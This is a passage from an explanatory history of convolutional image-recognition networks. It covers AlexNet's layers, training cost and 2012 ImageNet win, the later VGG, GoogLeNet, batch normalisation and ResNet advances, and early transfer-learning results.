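| 1 | 96 filters of 11 × 11 × 3 | 55 × 55 × 96 | 34,848 |
| | max pooling | 27 × 27 × 96 | |
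| 2 | 256 filters of 5 × 5 × 48 | 27 × 27 × 256 | 307,200 |
| | max pooling | 13 × 13 × 256 | |
| 3 | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 256 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 884,736 |
| 4 | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 663,552 |
| 5 | 256 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 × 256 | 442,368 |
| | max pooling | 6 × 6 × 256 | |
| 6 | fully connected | 4,096 | 37,748,736 |
| 7 | fully connected | 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
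| 8 | fully connected | 1,000 | 4,096,000 |

The last layer gives a score *s* for each of the 1,000 categories. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

With just three categories and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Layer 6 has about 38 million of the network's 61 million weights (the team rounds the total to 60 million). Its input is 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 numbers, and each of its 4,096 sums has a separate weight for every one of them. The five convolutional layers together have only 2.3 million weights, or 4% of the total.

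The convolutional layers do 92% of the network's multiplications, although the fully connected layers hold most of its weights. Layer 1 uses each of its 34,848 weights at 3,025 positions, which takes 105 million multiplications, while layer 6, which is fully connected, uses each of its weights once. This is why a fast program for convolution mattered so much, and why the team concentrated its precautions against overfitting on the fully connected layers.

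When Krizhevsky and colleagues removed any one of the network's middle convolutional layers, the top-1 error rose by about two percentage points, even though each of these layers has at most 1.5% of the weights. They took this as evidence that depth itself was important.

### What each ingredient did

Training a network of this size raised two problems. It could take too long, and the network could memorise the training pictures.

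The rectified linear unit (ReLU), the step that replaces negative numbers with zero, helped with the first. Earlier networks mostly used smooth curves such as tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Tanh flattens out as its input moves away from zero, and at an input of 2 its slope is only 0.07. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive layers, so three such layers shrink the error signal to 0.07³, or about 0.0003, of its original size. The slope of a ReLU is 1 for positive inputs, so the signal passes through at full strength.

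To measure the effect, the team trained two versions of a four-layer network on CIFAR-10, a small image collection. The version with ReLUs reached 25% training error six times faster than the version with tanh. This test did not measure how much accuracy ReLUs added on ImageNet, but faster training probably helped a lot indirectly, because Krizhevsky needed to train the network many times to find good settings. Hinton and Vinod Nair had already published on ReLUs in 2010.

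AlexNet was too large for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one card, so Krizhevsky put half of the filters on each of two cards. To save time, the cards exchanged results only at certain layers. Each filter in layer 2 received only the 48 grids from its own card, while each filter in layer 3 received all the grids from both cards. The two-card network's top-5 error was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of a one-card network with half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers. The split also caused the first-layer filters to specialize. In every training run, those on one card came to detect mostly edges, regardless of colour, and those on the other mostly colours.

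The team's simplest measure against memorising was to vary the pictures. Each time the program used a photograph, it cut out a random square of 224 by 224 pixels from the 256 by 256 image and flipped it half of the time. With 32 shifts in each direction and two orientations, a single photograph gives 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 versions, though they are very similar to each other. The team reports that without this step, overfitting would have forced them to use a much smaller network. The program also shifted the colours slightly, along the directions in which colours vary most across the training set, to imitate changes in lighting. The computer's ordinary processor prepared these versions while the graphics cards worked on the previous batch, so this added no training time.

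The other measure was dropout, which Hinton's group had recently developed. For each training picture, the program sets the output of each neuron (a weighted sum with its ReLU) in layers 6 and 7 to zero with a probability of one half. Suppose one neuron responds to a dog's white collar, and another only corrects the first one's mistakes on particular training pictures. Dropout removes the first neuron half of the time, and the second is then useless or harmful. Training therefore favours neurons that are useful in combination with many different others. For a new picture, the program uses all the neurons but halves their outputs, so that the next layer receives sums of about the same size as in training.

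Dropout also substitutes for an ensemble, with less computation. Every training picture goes through a different random selection of neurons, in effect a different network, and all these networks share their weights. Using all neurons at half strength approximates the average of the networks' predictions. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed. Layers 6 and 7 together have 54.5 million weights, almost nine-tenths of the total, so memorising was most likely there.

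The paper includes numbers for several of the other choices, in percentage points of error:

| Change | Fall in top-1 error | Fall in top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| More filters, split over two cards | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Scaling down a response when neighbouring filters also respond strongly | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Pooling windows that overlap | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Shifting the colours of training pictures | over 1 | not given |
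| Averaging the predictions for ten crops of each test picture | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The four top-5 figures add up to 4 points. On the 2010 contest's pictures, whose answers the organisers had released, AlexNet had a top-5 error of 17.0%, compared with 25.7% for the best published result with hand-designed features, a gap of 8.7 points. Adding up separate comparisons gives only a rough estimate, but it suggests that the measured refinements explain less than half of the gap. The rest presumably came from the underlying deep network, which learned its own features from 1.2 million pictures. Krizhevsky and colleagues give no ImageNet figure for dropout or random cropping, and say only that the network overfitted substantially without them.

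### What the training cost

Krizhevsky's program updated the weights after every 128 pictures and went through the training set about 90 times, for a total of about 840,000 updates. Each update also included 90% of the previous one, a technique called momentum. If the slope keeps pointing in the same direction, the steps build up to ten times their original length. The learning rate started at 0.01, and Krizhevsky lowered it by hand three times, dividing it by ten each time the error on a separate set of pictures stopped falling.

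One run took between five and six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, which sold for about $500 each. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates the amount of computation from these figures. Each card could perform at most 1.58 × 10¹² operations a second, and OpenAI assumes that the program achieved a third of that:

$$2 \times 1.58 \times 10^{12} \times 0.33 \times 5.5 \times 86{,}400 \approx 5 \times 10^{17}$$

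Here 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. OpenAI warns that this kind of estimate can easily be off by a factor of two, mainly because nobody recorded how much of the cards' capacity was in use.

The layer sizes allow a check that does not depend on the cards. One pass of a picture through the network takes about 724 million multiplications and as many additions. Going backwards to find the slopes takes about twice as much work as going forwards, so each picture costs roughly 6 × 724 million operations. For 1.2 million pictures and 90 passes,

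$$6 \times 7.24 \times 10^{8} \times 1.2 \times 10^{6} \times 90 \approx 4.7 \times 10^{17}$$

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) instead count 630 million connections in the slides for their workshop talk, which has the same title as the paper. That count would give 4.1 × 10¹⁷. All three figures are close enough for us to trust the order of magnitude.

At this rate the two cards processed about 230 pictures a second. If the 60-fold speedup that Cireşan's group had measured also applied here, the same run would have taken about a year on an ordinary processor. Runs that long would have ruled out the repeated adjustments that took up most of the project.

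The whole project cost more than a single run. Krizhevsky trained many versions over a year, and the final entry combined seven networks, two of which had first been trained on a much larger set of pictures. Still, any university department could have bought the equipment, and a rival group could have afforded to do the same work. Probably few groups had both someone who could write the GPU program and the conviction that the attempt was worth a year.

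### The result

Teams could submit several entries, and SuperVision submitted two. ImageNet's results page lists their top-5 errors as 16.422% and 15.315%. The test had 100 pictures for each of the 1,000 categories, so the two entries made 16,422 and 15,315 mistakes. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team called ISI, made 26,172.

| Entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| One AlexNet | 18.2% |
| Five AlexNets averaged, contest data only | 16.4% |
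| Seven networks averaged, with extra ImageNet data | 15.3% |
| ISI (University of Tokyo) | 26.2% |
| Oxford | 27.0% |
| Xerox and INRIA | 27.1% |
| University of Amsterdam | 29.6% |

The two additional networks in the 15.3% entry had a sixth convolutional layer. The team pretrained them on all of ImageNet as it stood in late 2011, about 15 million pictures in 22,000 categories, and then fine-tuned them on the contest's pictures. The 16.4% result is fairer for comparing methods, because that entry used the same training data as its rivals. Krizhevsky and colleagues write in their 2017 prologue that their network "almost halved" the error rate, which slightly overstates the reduction of 41% with the extra data and 37% without it.

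The network itself contributed more to the win than averaging or additional data. A single network had an error of 18.2%, eight points lower than ISI's entry, which combined classifiers using four kinds of features. The four best teams with hand-designed features finished within three and a half points of one another, which suggests that they were all close to the limit of their shared approach at the time.

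SuperVision beat ISI in nearly all categories, according to a later analysis by ImageNet. It also won the task of naming an object and drawing a box around it, with an error of 33.5% against Oxford's 50.0%. However, it was not consistently ahead in the 239 categories whose objects were hardest to locate. ISI won the third task, telling apart 120 breeds of dog, which SuperVision did not enter.

Krizhevsky and colleagues also tested the network on an older version of ImageNet with 10,184 categories. Its top-5 error there was 40.9%, compared with 60.9% for the best published method. Just before its final layer, the network represents each picture as a list of 4,096 numbers. For a given test picture, the researchers searched for the training pictures with the most similar lists. An elephant brought up other elephants and a dog brought up other dogs, in a variety of poses. The matching pictures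 often had very different pixels, so comparing raw pixels would have missed them. These are selected examples, so they don't measure how often the search finds the right kind of object.

### How researchers reacted

The teams presented their methods on 12 October 2012 at a workshop in Florence, during the European Conference on Computer Vision. According to the slides by Deng, Berg and colleagues (2012), *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012*, Oxford and ISI spoke first and SuperVision had the last 25 minutes before the general discussion. The slides end with the question of whether to hold the contest again in 2013.

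LeCun was in the audience and called the result a turning point. Many experienced vision researchers were impressed but not convinced, Malik among them, and their doubts were sensible ones. The network named one object per picture, and nobody knew whether the approach would also work for other tasks, such as object detection. The result might depend on settings that only Krizhevsky could get right. There was a theoretical worry as well. Gradient descent only ever moves downhill, so it may stop in a shallow dip of the loss when much better weights exist elsewhere, and no theorem guaranteed that it would end up anywhere good. (In the same month Andrej Karpathy, then a student at Stanford, published an essay on how far computers were from understanding a picture.)

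Other groups could test these doubts themselves because the team had made its GPU routines public. Google asked an intern, Wojciech Zaremba, to rebuild the network from the paper, and for a time the company called its version WojNet. Within a year or two, many laboratories had trained such networks successfully, and some had adapted AlexNet to object detection. Malik investigated in his own laboratory and changed his mind. He later described the paper as the one that led computer vision to accept deep learning. The theoretical question remained open, but it mattered much less as gradient descent kept working in practice.

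Companies reacted faster than the sceptics. Krizhevsky told Quartz that the weeks after the contest became "kind of surreal" as offers to buy the team's work arrived by email. The three formed a company, DNNresearch, and soon sold it to Google, which hired all of them. Google named networks after their creators, so WojNet became AlexNet.

Google thereby came to own the original program, which is why the public did not see it until March 2025. In 2020, Hsu asked Krizhevsky about releasing it, and the museum and Google then took five years to agree on a release. They also had to establish which program to publish, because Krizhevsky had revised the code many times and much of the code online called "AlexNet" was other people's reconstruction from the paper. The released code is the 2012 version, so readers can now check details that the paper left out or got slightly wrong, such as the width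 of the input.

The next contest showed how quickly opinion had changed. SuperVision was the only team to enter a convolutional network in 2012, but Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority of entries in 2013 used one.

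## 2013 to 2015: deeper networks cut the error further

Between 2012 and 2015, the winning top-5 error in the ImageNet contest fell from 16.4% to 3.57%. The pictures and the 1,000 categories stayed the same over those years, according to ImageNet's (2015) contest rules. The winners also kept AlexNet's basic recipe, a convolutional network trained by gradient descent on graphics cards. But they changed the arrangement of the layers and especially their number, which rose from eight in AlexNet to 152 in the deepest network of 2015.

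The winning figures all come from ensembles, which do better than any one of their networks, so the table separates ensemble results from single-network results. Its figures come from the contest's results pages and two papers: Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, and He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*.

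| Entry | Layers | One network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 8 | 18.2%* | 16.4% |
| Clarifai, 2013 contest | – | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| VGG, 2014 contest | 16 to 19 | 8.4% | 7.3% |
| GoogLeNet, 2014 contest | 22 | 7.9%* | 6.7% |
| Microsoft, February 2015 | 22 | 5.7%* | 4.9% |
| GoogLeNet with batch normalisation, 2015 | about 30 | 5.8%* | 4.8% |
| ResNet, 2015 contest | 152 | 4.5%* | 3.57% |

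The starred figures are for the 50,000 validation pictures, whose labels the entrants had, and the others are for the contest's test pictures. Averaging lowered the error by 0.8 to 1.8 points each time, so most of the progress came from better individual networks.

### 2013: making a network's responses visible

A filter in AlexNet's first layer is easy to inspect because its weights correspond to pixels, and a program can display them as a small picture. Later filters take their input from dozens or hundreds of grids of responses, so a viewer can't interpret their weights. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University complained that improving such a network was therefore trial and error. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), they worked around this problem by running the network backwards.

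Their program first passes a photograph through the network as usual. It picks one strong response, say in layer 4, and sets all the others in that layer to zero. Then it reverses the layers one at a time until it reaches the pixels:

- To reverse pooling, it uses a record of where each maximum was. If a block with the rows 0 40 and 10 5 became 40 on the way up, the program puts 40 back in the top right corner and zeros in the other three places.
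- It replaces negative numbers with zero, as the ReLU does.
- To reverse a convolution, it applies the same filters flipped top to bottom and left to right. This spreads each response back over the area it came from, in proportion to the weights.

The result is a small image of the pattern that caused the response, and producing it requires no additional training. Zeiler and Fergus did this for each filter's nine strongest responses in the validation pictures and set the results beside the original photographs.

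Filters in layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. In layer 3 they responded to textures such as mesh, and to printed text. Layer 4 had filters for dogs' faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 had filters for whole objects, such as keyboards, in many positions. The nine photographs for one filter in layer 5 seemed to have nothing in common, but the reconstructions showed that the filter was responding to the grass in the background.

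The method also exposed two faults in AlexNet. Many of its first-layer filters responded mainly to very fine or very coarse patterns, with few in between. The second layer contained false patterns, which Zeiler and Fergus traced to the first layer's step of four pixels. Stripes that repeat every five pixels, sampled at every fourth pixel, look like broad stripes that repeat every 20. Zeiler and Fergus shrank the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and halved the step to two. Their own copy of AlexNet had a top-5 error of 18.1% on the validation pictures, and the corrected network had 16.5%. An ensemble of six corrected networks, some with more filters, reached 14.8% on the test pictures.

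They also checked whether the network was recognising the object or only its surroundings, by sliding a grey square across a picture and recording the output at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top answer became "tennis ball". This is good evidence for the pictures they show, but they show only three.

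A person has to decide what each reconstruction depicts, and *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) calls this subjectivity a major weakness of the approach. The reversed pooling step also reuses positions recorded from the photograph, so some of the photograph's structure comes back regardless of what the filter detects. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) found that, in a network without pooling, the method produced no recognisable structure for the higher layers.

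Zeiler entered the 2013 contest under the name Clarifai and won. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* lists an error of 11.7% for his ensemble, 12.5% for a single network and 11.2% for an ensemble that included a network trained on extra data. According to Clarifai's summary, the visualisations guided the choice of design, a network with 65 million weights, but the summary does not describe the layers. The published corrections removed about 1.6 points of error, while Clarifai's single network had an error almost six points lower than a single AlexNet's, so other changes must have mattered more. Some may have resembled the changes made by Andrew Howard, whose ensemble reached 13.6% largely by varying the crops, colours and sizes of the pictures. Hand-designed features had also improved, and the best entry that used them alone had an error of 22.4%, almost four points lower than the 2012 runner-up's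 but nearly twice Clarifai's.

Zeiler and Fergus also removed layers from their copy of AlexNet and retrained it each time. Without two of the middle convolutional layers, the error rose from 18.1% to 22.1%, and without the two large fully connected layers it rose to 22.4%. With all four removed, the network was only four layers deep and the error was 50.1%. This much larger increase suggested that depth mattered, and the networks that came next were deeper.

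### 2014: VGG and small filters

Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman, of Oxford's Visual Geometry Group (VGG), tested the effect of depth by building a series of networks that differed only in their number of layers. To make the deeper ones practical, they used 3-by-3 filters almost everywhere.

Two such layers in a row cover the same area as one layer of 5 by 5 filters. Each output of the second layer draws on a 3 by 3 block of first-layer outputs. The outputs at the edge of that block each reach one pixel further out, so the pair covers 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 pixels in each direction. If there are *C* grids of responses going in and *C* coming out of each layer, the numbers of weights are

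$$2 \times 3^2 \times C^2 = 18C^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 5^2 \times C^2 = 25C^2$$

With 256 grids, two layers of 3 by 3 filters have 1.18 million weights, while a single layer of 5 by 5 filters has 1.64 million. Three layers of 3 by 3 filters cover 7 by 7 pixels with 27*C*² weights, where *C* is the number of grids, compared with 49*C*² for a single layer of 7 by 7 filters. A stack of small filters can't reproduce every large filter, but the ReLUs between its layers let it compute functions that no single filter can. When Simonyan and Zisserman replaced each pair of 3 by 3 layers in a 13-layer network with one layer of 5 by 5 filters, the top-1 error rose by seven points.

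Depth helped up to a point. These are the top-5 errors of single networks on validation pictures, all trained and tested at one picture size:

| Layers with weights | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| 11 | 10.4% |
| 13 | 9.9% |
| 16 | 8.8% |
| 19 | 9.0% |

Resizing the training pictures at random, so that objects appeared larger or smaller, lowered the last two figures to 8.1% and 8.0%. One of AlexNet's refinements was to scale down a response when neighbouring filters also responded strongly, but this made no difference in the 11-layer VGG network.

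VGG used an ensemble of seven networks to come second in the 2014 contest, with an error of 7.3%. The 16-layer network has 138 million weights, more than twice as many as AlexNet. About 103 million of them are in the first fully connected layer, which takes 7 × 7 × 512 numbers as input and produces 4,096. Training one network took two to three weeks on four graphics cards.

### 2014: GoogLeNet and parallel filters

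A Google team won with a network called GoogLeNet. Its error was 6.7%, also from seven networks combined. In *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) aimed to make a network deeper and wider without increasing the computation it needed.

Designers previously had to choose one filter size for each layer, but GoogLeNet uses several at once. It is built from nine copies of a unit called an Inception module, which *Learning Abstract Classes using Deep Learning* (2016) describes in an appendix. Each module applies 1 by 1, 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 filters and a pooling step to the same input, then stacks the resulting grids so that the next module can use both small details and larger shapes.

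Done naively, this would be expensive, so the module first reduces the number of grids with 1 by 1 filters. Such a filter covers only one position, but it takes a weighted sum of all the grids there. Suppose 192 grids come in and the module needs 32 filters of 5 by 5. Applied directly, the filters have

$$5^2 \times 192 \times 32 = 153{,}600$$

weights. If 16 filters of 1 by 1 first condense the 192 grids to 16, the total is

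$$192 \times 16 + 5^2 \times 16 \times 32 = 15{,}872$$

This is about a tenth as many, and the number of multiplications falls by the same factor. The condensing step can lose information, but training sets its weights, so it tends to keep information that helps distinguish the categories.

GoogLeNet also averages each final grid down to a single number before the last layer, so it doesn't need the huge fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG. The survey *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018) gives GoogLeNet's size and computation. The other figures come from the layer sizes and from the papers by Simonyan and Zisserman and by He and colleagues.

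| Network | Weights | Multiplications per picture |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 61 million | 0.7 billion |
| VGG, 16 layers | 138 million | 15.3 billion |
| GoogLeNet | 7 million | 1.5 billion |

(The survey describes GoogLeNet's computation as lower than AlexNet's, but it is about twice as high.)

GoogLeNet's main advantage over VGG was that it used fewer parameters and less computation. Their accuracy was similar when Kaiming He and colleagues compared single networks on ten crops of each validation picture, with an error of 9.2% for GoogLeNet and 9.3% for the 16-layer VGG network. After the contest, Simonyan and Zisserman improved VGG's training and testing, and got errors of 7.0% with one network and 6.8% with two.

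### Why deep networks were hard to train

Simonyan and Zisserman first trained an 11-layer network, then copied seven of its layers into their deeper networks and continued training from there, instead of starting from random weights. GoogLeNet had two extra outputs, after its third and sixth modules, each with its own loss. These gave the early layers an error signal that had not passed through the whole network.

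Both teams had to keep numbers from shrinking or growing too much as they passed through many layers. Each layer changes their typical size by some factor. If every layer halves them, they shrink to about a millionth of their original size after 20 layers, and if every layer doubles them, they grow about a millionfold. The slopes in backpropagation can shrink or grow in the same way, and when they become tiny, the early layers barely learn. ReLUs had removed one cause of shrinking slopes, but the slopes still depended on the size of the random starting weights.

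**Initialisation.** In February 2015, four researchers at Microsoft worked out what that size should be. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, start from a sum *y* over *n* inputs *x*, with independent random weights *w* that average zero. The variance of *y*, its average squared distance from the mean, is

$$\mathrm{Var}[y] = n \, \mathrm{Var}[w] \, \mathrm{E}[x^2]$$

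where E[*x*²] is the average square of an input. The inputs come out of the previous layer's ReLU. Before the ReLU, positive and negative values are equally likely, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, which halves the average square. From layer *l* − 1 to layer *l*, therefore,

$$\mathrm{Var}[y_l] = \tfrac{1}{2} \, n_l \, \mathrm{Var}[w_l] \, \mathrm{Var}[y_{l-1}]$$

The variance stays constant if the factor in front of the last term is 1. This requires starting weights with a standard deviation of

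$$\sqrt{2/n_l}$$

Calculating the slopes backwards through the network gives nearly the same rule. A 3 by 3 filter over 256 grids has *n* = 2,304, so its weights should start at about 0.03. AlexNet had used 0.01 in every layer. He and colleagues calculated that starting at 0.01 in a 13-layer VGG network would shrink the slopes to about 1/17,000 of their proper size between the tenth convolutional layer and the second.

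An older rule, published by Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio in 2010, did not account for the ReLU and gave √(1/*n*). The two rules differ by a factor of 1.4 per layer, which compounds to about 33,000 over 30 layers. In the experiments, a 22-layer network learned with either rule, but a 30-layer network learned only with the new one.

However, the 30-layer network was less accurate than a similar 14-layer network, with a top-5 error of 16.6% compared with 13.3%. The new rule had made very deep networks trainable, but He and colleagues did not yet know why the extra layers increased the error.

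**A learned rectifier.** The same paper replaced the ReLU with a version that lets part of a negative input through:

$$f(y) = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } y > 0 \\ a\,y & \text{if } y \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Gradient descent learns a separate *a* for each filter, along with the weights. Each *a* starts at 0.25, so an input of −4 initially becomes −1. In the 14-layer network, this reduced the top-5 error from 13.3% to 12.8% with almost no extra computation. After training, *a* averaged about 0.6 in the first layer and less than 0.3 in most later layers. He and colleagues suggest that the first layer benefits from keeping negative responses because it has few filters, and an edge that is dark on the left is as informative as one that is dark on the right.

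For their best result, they made a network wider instead of much deeper. A 19-layer network with ordinary ReLUs had an error of 6.51% on the validation pictures. The learned rectifier reduced it to 6.28%, three more layers to 6.27%, and many more filters to 5.71%. An ensemble of six networks had an error of 4.94% on the test pictures, slightly below the 5.1% of one trained person on a sample of them. The ensemble got every test picture right in 113 of the 1,000 categories, but it missed 49% of letter openers.

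**Batch normalisation.** A good starting size does not guarantee a good size later, because training changes the weights. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google addressed this in early 2015 by having the network correct the scale at every step. For each filter, batch normalisation takes all the responses *x* in the current batch of pictures, subtracts their mean *μ* and divides by their standard deviation *σ*:

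$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} \qquad\qquad y = \gamma \hat{x} + \beta$$

The tiny constant *ε* prevents division by zero. Gradient descent learns *γ* and *β*, which let the network use a different scale and centre if that works better.

Suppose a filter's responses are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is 2.24, so they are normalised to −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If an earlier layer's weights doubled and the responses became 4, 8, 12 and 16, the normalised values would be the same. When the trained network classifies new pictures, it uses fixed averages from training, so the answer for one picture does not depend on which others are in the batch.

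A version of GoogLeNet with batch normalisation had an error rate of 5.8% on the validation pictures as a single network and 4.8% on the test pictures as an ensemble.

### 2015: ResNet

By the end of 2015, researchers could train a network of 30 layers or more from random weights, but past a certain depth the results still got worse. Kaiming He and colleagues studied this in their December paper using networks they called plain, which were stacks of 3 by 3 convolutions with batch normalisation. On the ImageNet validation pictures, an 18-layer plain network had a top-1 error of 27.9%, and a 34-layer one had 28.5%.

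The 34-layer network also did worse than the shallower one on its own training pictures, throughout training. Overfitting would not explain this, because a network that overfits does well on its training pictures and worse on new ones.

This was odd, because a deeper network can in principle always do at least as well as a shallower one. Copying the 18 trained layers and adding 16 that pass on their input unchanged would give the same error. So a good set of weights existed, but gradient descent did not find it. Training three times as long did not solve the problem.

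### How the shortcut works

Passing an input through unchanged is awkward for ordinary layers. With 64 input grids, each 3 by 3 filter has 576 weights. To reproduce one grid exactly, a filter needs a weight of 1 at its centre position for that grid and 0 for the other 575. Training starts from random values and has to reach this pattern in every filter in the layer.

He and colleagues made it the default by adding a connection that skips over two layers and adds their input to their output:

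$$y = F(x) + x$$

Here *x* is the block's input and *F*(*x*) is what the two layers compute from it. If the block should pass its input through unchanged, its weights only have to go to zero. If the input is 5 and the ideal output is 5.2, the layers only have to produce the difference, 0.2. This difference is the "residual" that gives the residual network, or ResNet, its name. The shortcut has no weights and requires one addition per number. Where a block changes the number of grids, the shortcut can fill the missing ones with zeros or use 1 by 1 filters to match the sizes.

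The shortcut also changes how slopes travel backwards. In a simplified case with a single number per layer, a block with a shortcut multiplies the slope by 1 + *F*′(*x*), where *F*′ is the slope of the two layers. Call this inner slope *a* for one block and *b* for the next. The factors for the pair are

$$\text{plain: } ab \qquad\qquad \text{with shortcuts: } (1+a)(1+b) = 1 + a + b + ab$$

If *a* and *b* are both 0.1, the plain pair reduces the error signal to 0.01 of its size, while the pair with shortcuts passes on 1.21. The 1 in the sum is the route through both shortcuts, and it is there however small *a* and *b* become. (In the real network a ReLU follows each addition, so this route is not completely clear.)

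### Plain and shortcut networks compared

Since the shortcuts add no weights, He and colleagues could compare networks that were identical in everything else. These are top-1 errors of single networks on the validation pictures:

| Layers | Plain | With shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

At 18 layers the shortcuts made almost no difference to the final error, although training went faster. At 34 layers they lowered the error by 3.5 points, and the deeper network now had lower error than the 18-layer one. Its training error was lower too, so the shortcuts had fixed the problem seen in the plain networks. They cut the 34-layer network's top-5 error from 10.0% to 7.8%, and giving every shortcut its own weights lowered it slightly further, to 7.4%.

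The team found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, the collection of tiny pictures. A plain network with 110 layers had an error above 60%, while one with shortcuts had 6.4% in the best of five runs. Even a network with 1,202 layers trained easily and got fewer than 0.1% of its training pictures wrong. Its error on new pictures was 7.9%, higher than the 6.4% with 110 layers. This time the likely cause was overfitting, because the network had 19 million weights and only 50,000 training pictures.

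### Why shortcuts help

Kaiming He and colleagues doubted that shortcuts help mainly by stopping the slopes from vanishing, the usual explanation given above. Their plain networks used batch normalisation, and the slopes they measured in those networks were a healthy size. They guessed that deep plain networks learn exponentially slowly, and left the reason for later study.

"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" suggests that most layers in a deep network need to change their input only slightly, and that small changes are easier to learn as differences from the input. Measurements inside the CIFAR-10 networks showed that layers generally had smaller responses in networks with shortcuts than in plain ones, and that the responses were smaller still in deeper networks with shortcuts. This fits the explanation, but it doesn't show that small changes make training easier.

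Andreas Veit and colleagues proposed in 2016 that a ResNet behaves like an ensemble. The signal can go through or around each block, so two consecutive blocks give four routes from input to output, and *n* blocks give 2ⁿ. Most of these routes are much shorter than the full depth. When Veit's group deleted a single block from a trained ResNet, the error barely changed, whereas deleting a layer from a VGG network ruined its accuracy. On this view, shortcuts mostly avoid the difficulty of training very long routes rather than solving it.

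David Balduzzi and colleagues argued in 2017 that the slopes in deep plain networks are reasonable in size but erratic in direction. Two almost identical inputs give nearly unrelated slopes, so a step that helps with one may not help with the other. This would explain why He and colleagues found slopes of a healthy size in networks that learned badly. Shortcuts make the slopes much more consistent. The explanations are compatible, since a signal that mostly takes short routes would also be less erratic.

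### The 152-layer networks and the 2015 contest

To make their networks deeper without too much extra computation, He and colleagues borrowed the idea of condensing grids with 1 by 1 filters. In one type of block they used, 1 by 1 filters reduce 256 grids to 64, 3 by 3 filters process the 64, and more 1 by 1 filters restore the 256. The block has about 70,000 weights, compared with 1.18 million for two ordinary 3 by 3 layers on 256 grids.

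With these blocks, the error kept falling as the team added layers. The best single networks had top-5 errors on the validation pictures of 5.25% with 50 layers, 4.60% with 101 and 4.49% with 152. Going from 101 to 152 layers lowered the error by only about a tenth of a point, but a single 152-layer network now beat every earlier ensemble. It needed 11.3 billion multiplications per picture, fewer than the 16-layer VGG network.

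For the contest, the team averaged six networks of different depths, only two of which had 152 layers, and reached 3.57% error on the test pictures. ImageNet had dropped classification as a separate task that year. Teams had to submit a box with each of their five labels, though the box could be the whole picture, and classification error could still be calculated easily from the labels. NUIST, a team from Nanjing, reported 4.35% using extra training data.

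The organisers announced the results on 10 December 2015. The Microsoft team also won the contest's object detection task, with a detector built on the same kind of network.

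## 2013 to 2015: locating every object in a picture

AlexNet could name the main object in a photograph, but the sceptics at the 2012 workshop wanted to know whether such a network would also help with object detection. One obstacle was a shortage of training data. The 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC, a standard detection test, had only about 5,000 training pictures, which a network with 60 million weights would quickly memorise. Researchers solved this by starting with a network already trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled pictures.

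### Why features learned for classification are reusable

To tell 1,000 categories apart, a network has to respond to fur, wheels, feathers, printed text and many other features that also appear in pictures of other things. All its layers can therefore be reused for a different list of categories except the last, which computes one sum for each of the original categories.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured this layer by layer. They randomly divided the 1,000 contest categories into halves A and B, each with about 645,000 pictures, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. They then copied the first few layers of network A, froze their weights, and trained new later layers to recognise the B categories. The resulting network was about as accurate as one trained only on B when they copied one or two layers, but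 clearly less accurate when they copied four or more.

Specialised features only partly explained the drop in accuracy. As a control, the team copied layers from network B itself and retrained the rest on B's data. Accuracy still fell, and it fell most when they copied four or five layers. They think neighbouring layers adapt to each other during training, and new layers cannot restore the match while the earlier ones are frozen. In layers 6 and 7, specialisation mattered more than this adaptation.

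Fine-tuning the copied layers removed the loss. Networks that started from A's layers even beat those trained on B from scratch by an average of 1.6 percentage points, although B had plenty of pictures. Copying helped less when A held only man-made objects and B only natural ones. Liu, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations*, likewise found that transfer depends on how similar the pictures and labels are. They add that pretrained weights keep the size of the slopes in backpropagation steadier, which makes later training easier.

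### Frozen features on new tasks

Donahue, Jia and colleagues at Berkeley had already tried the simplest kind of reuse in *DeCAF* (2013). They trained a copy of AlexNet on the contest's pictures and then kept all its weights fixed. For each picture in a new collection, they took the 4,096 numbers from layer 6 or 7. They then trained only a linear classifier on the numbers from the whole collection.

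On Caltech-101, a collection of 101 object categories, a classifier using the network's features reached 86.9% accuracy with 30 training pictures per category. The best earlier system, which combined five hand-designed features, reached 84.3%. On 200 species of birds the network's features scored 58.8% against 56.8%, and on 397 kinds of scene, such as diners and mosques, 40.9% against 38.0%. The difference was much larger when the training and test photographs were of different types. A classifier trained on Amazon product photos and tested on webcam pictures of the same kinds of office object was right 52% of the time with the network's features and 11% with SURF, a hand-designed feature.

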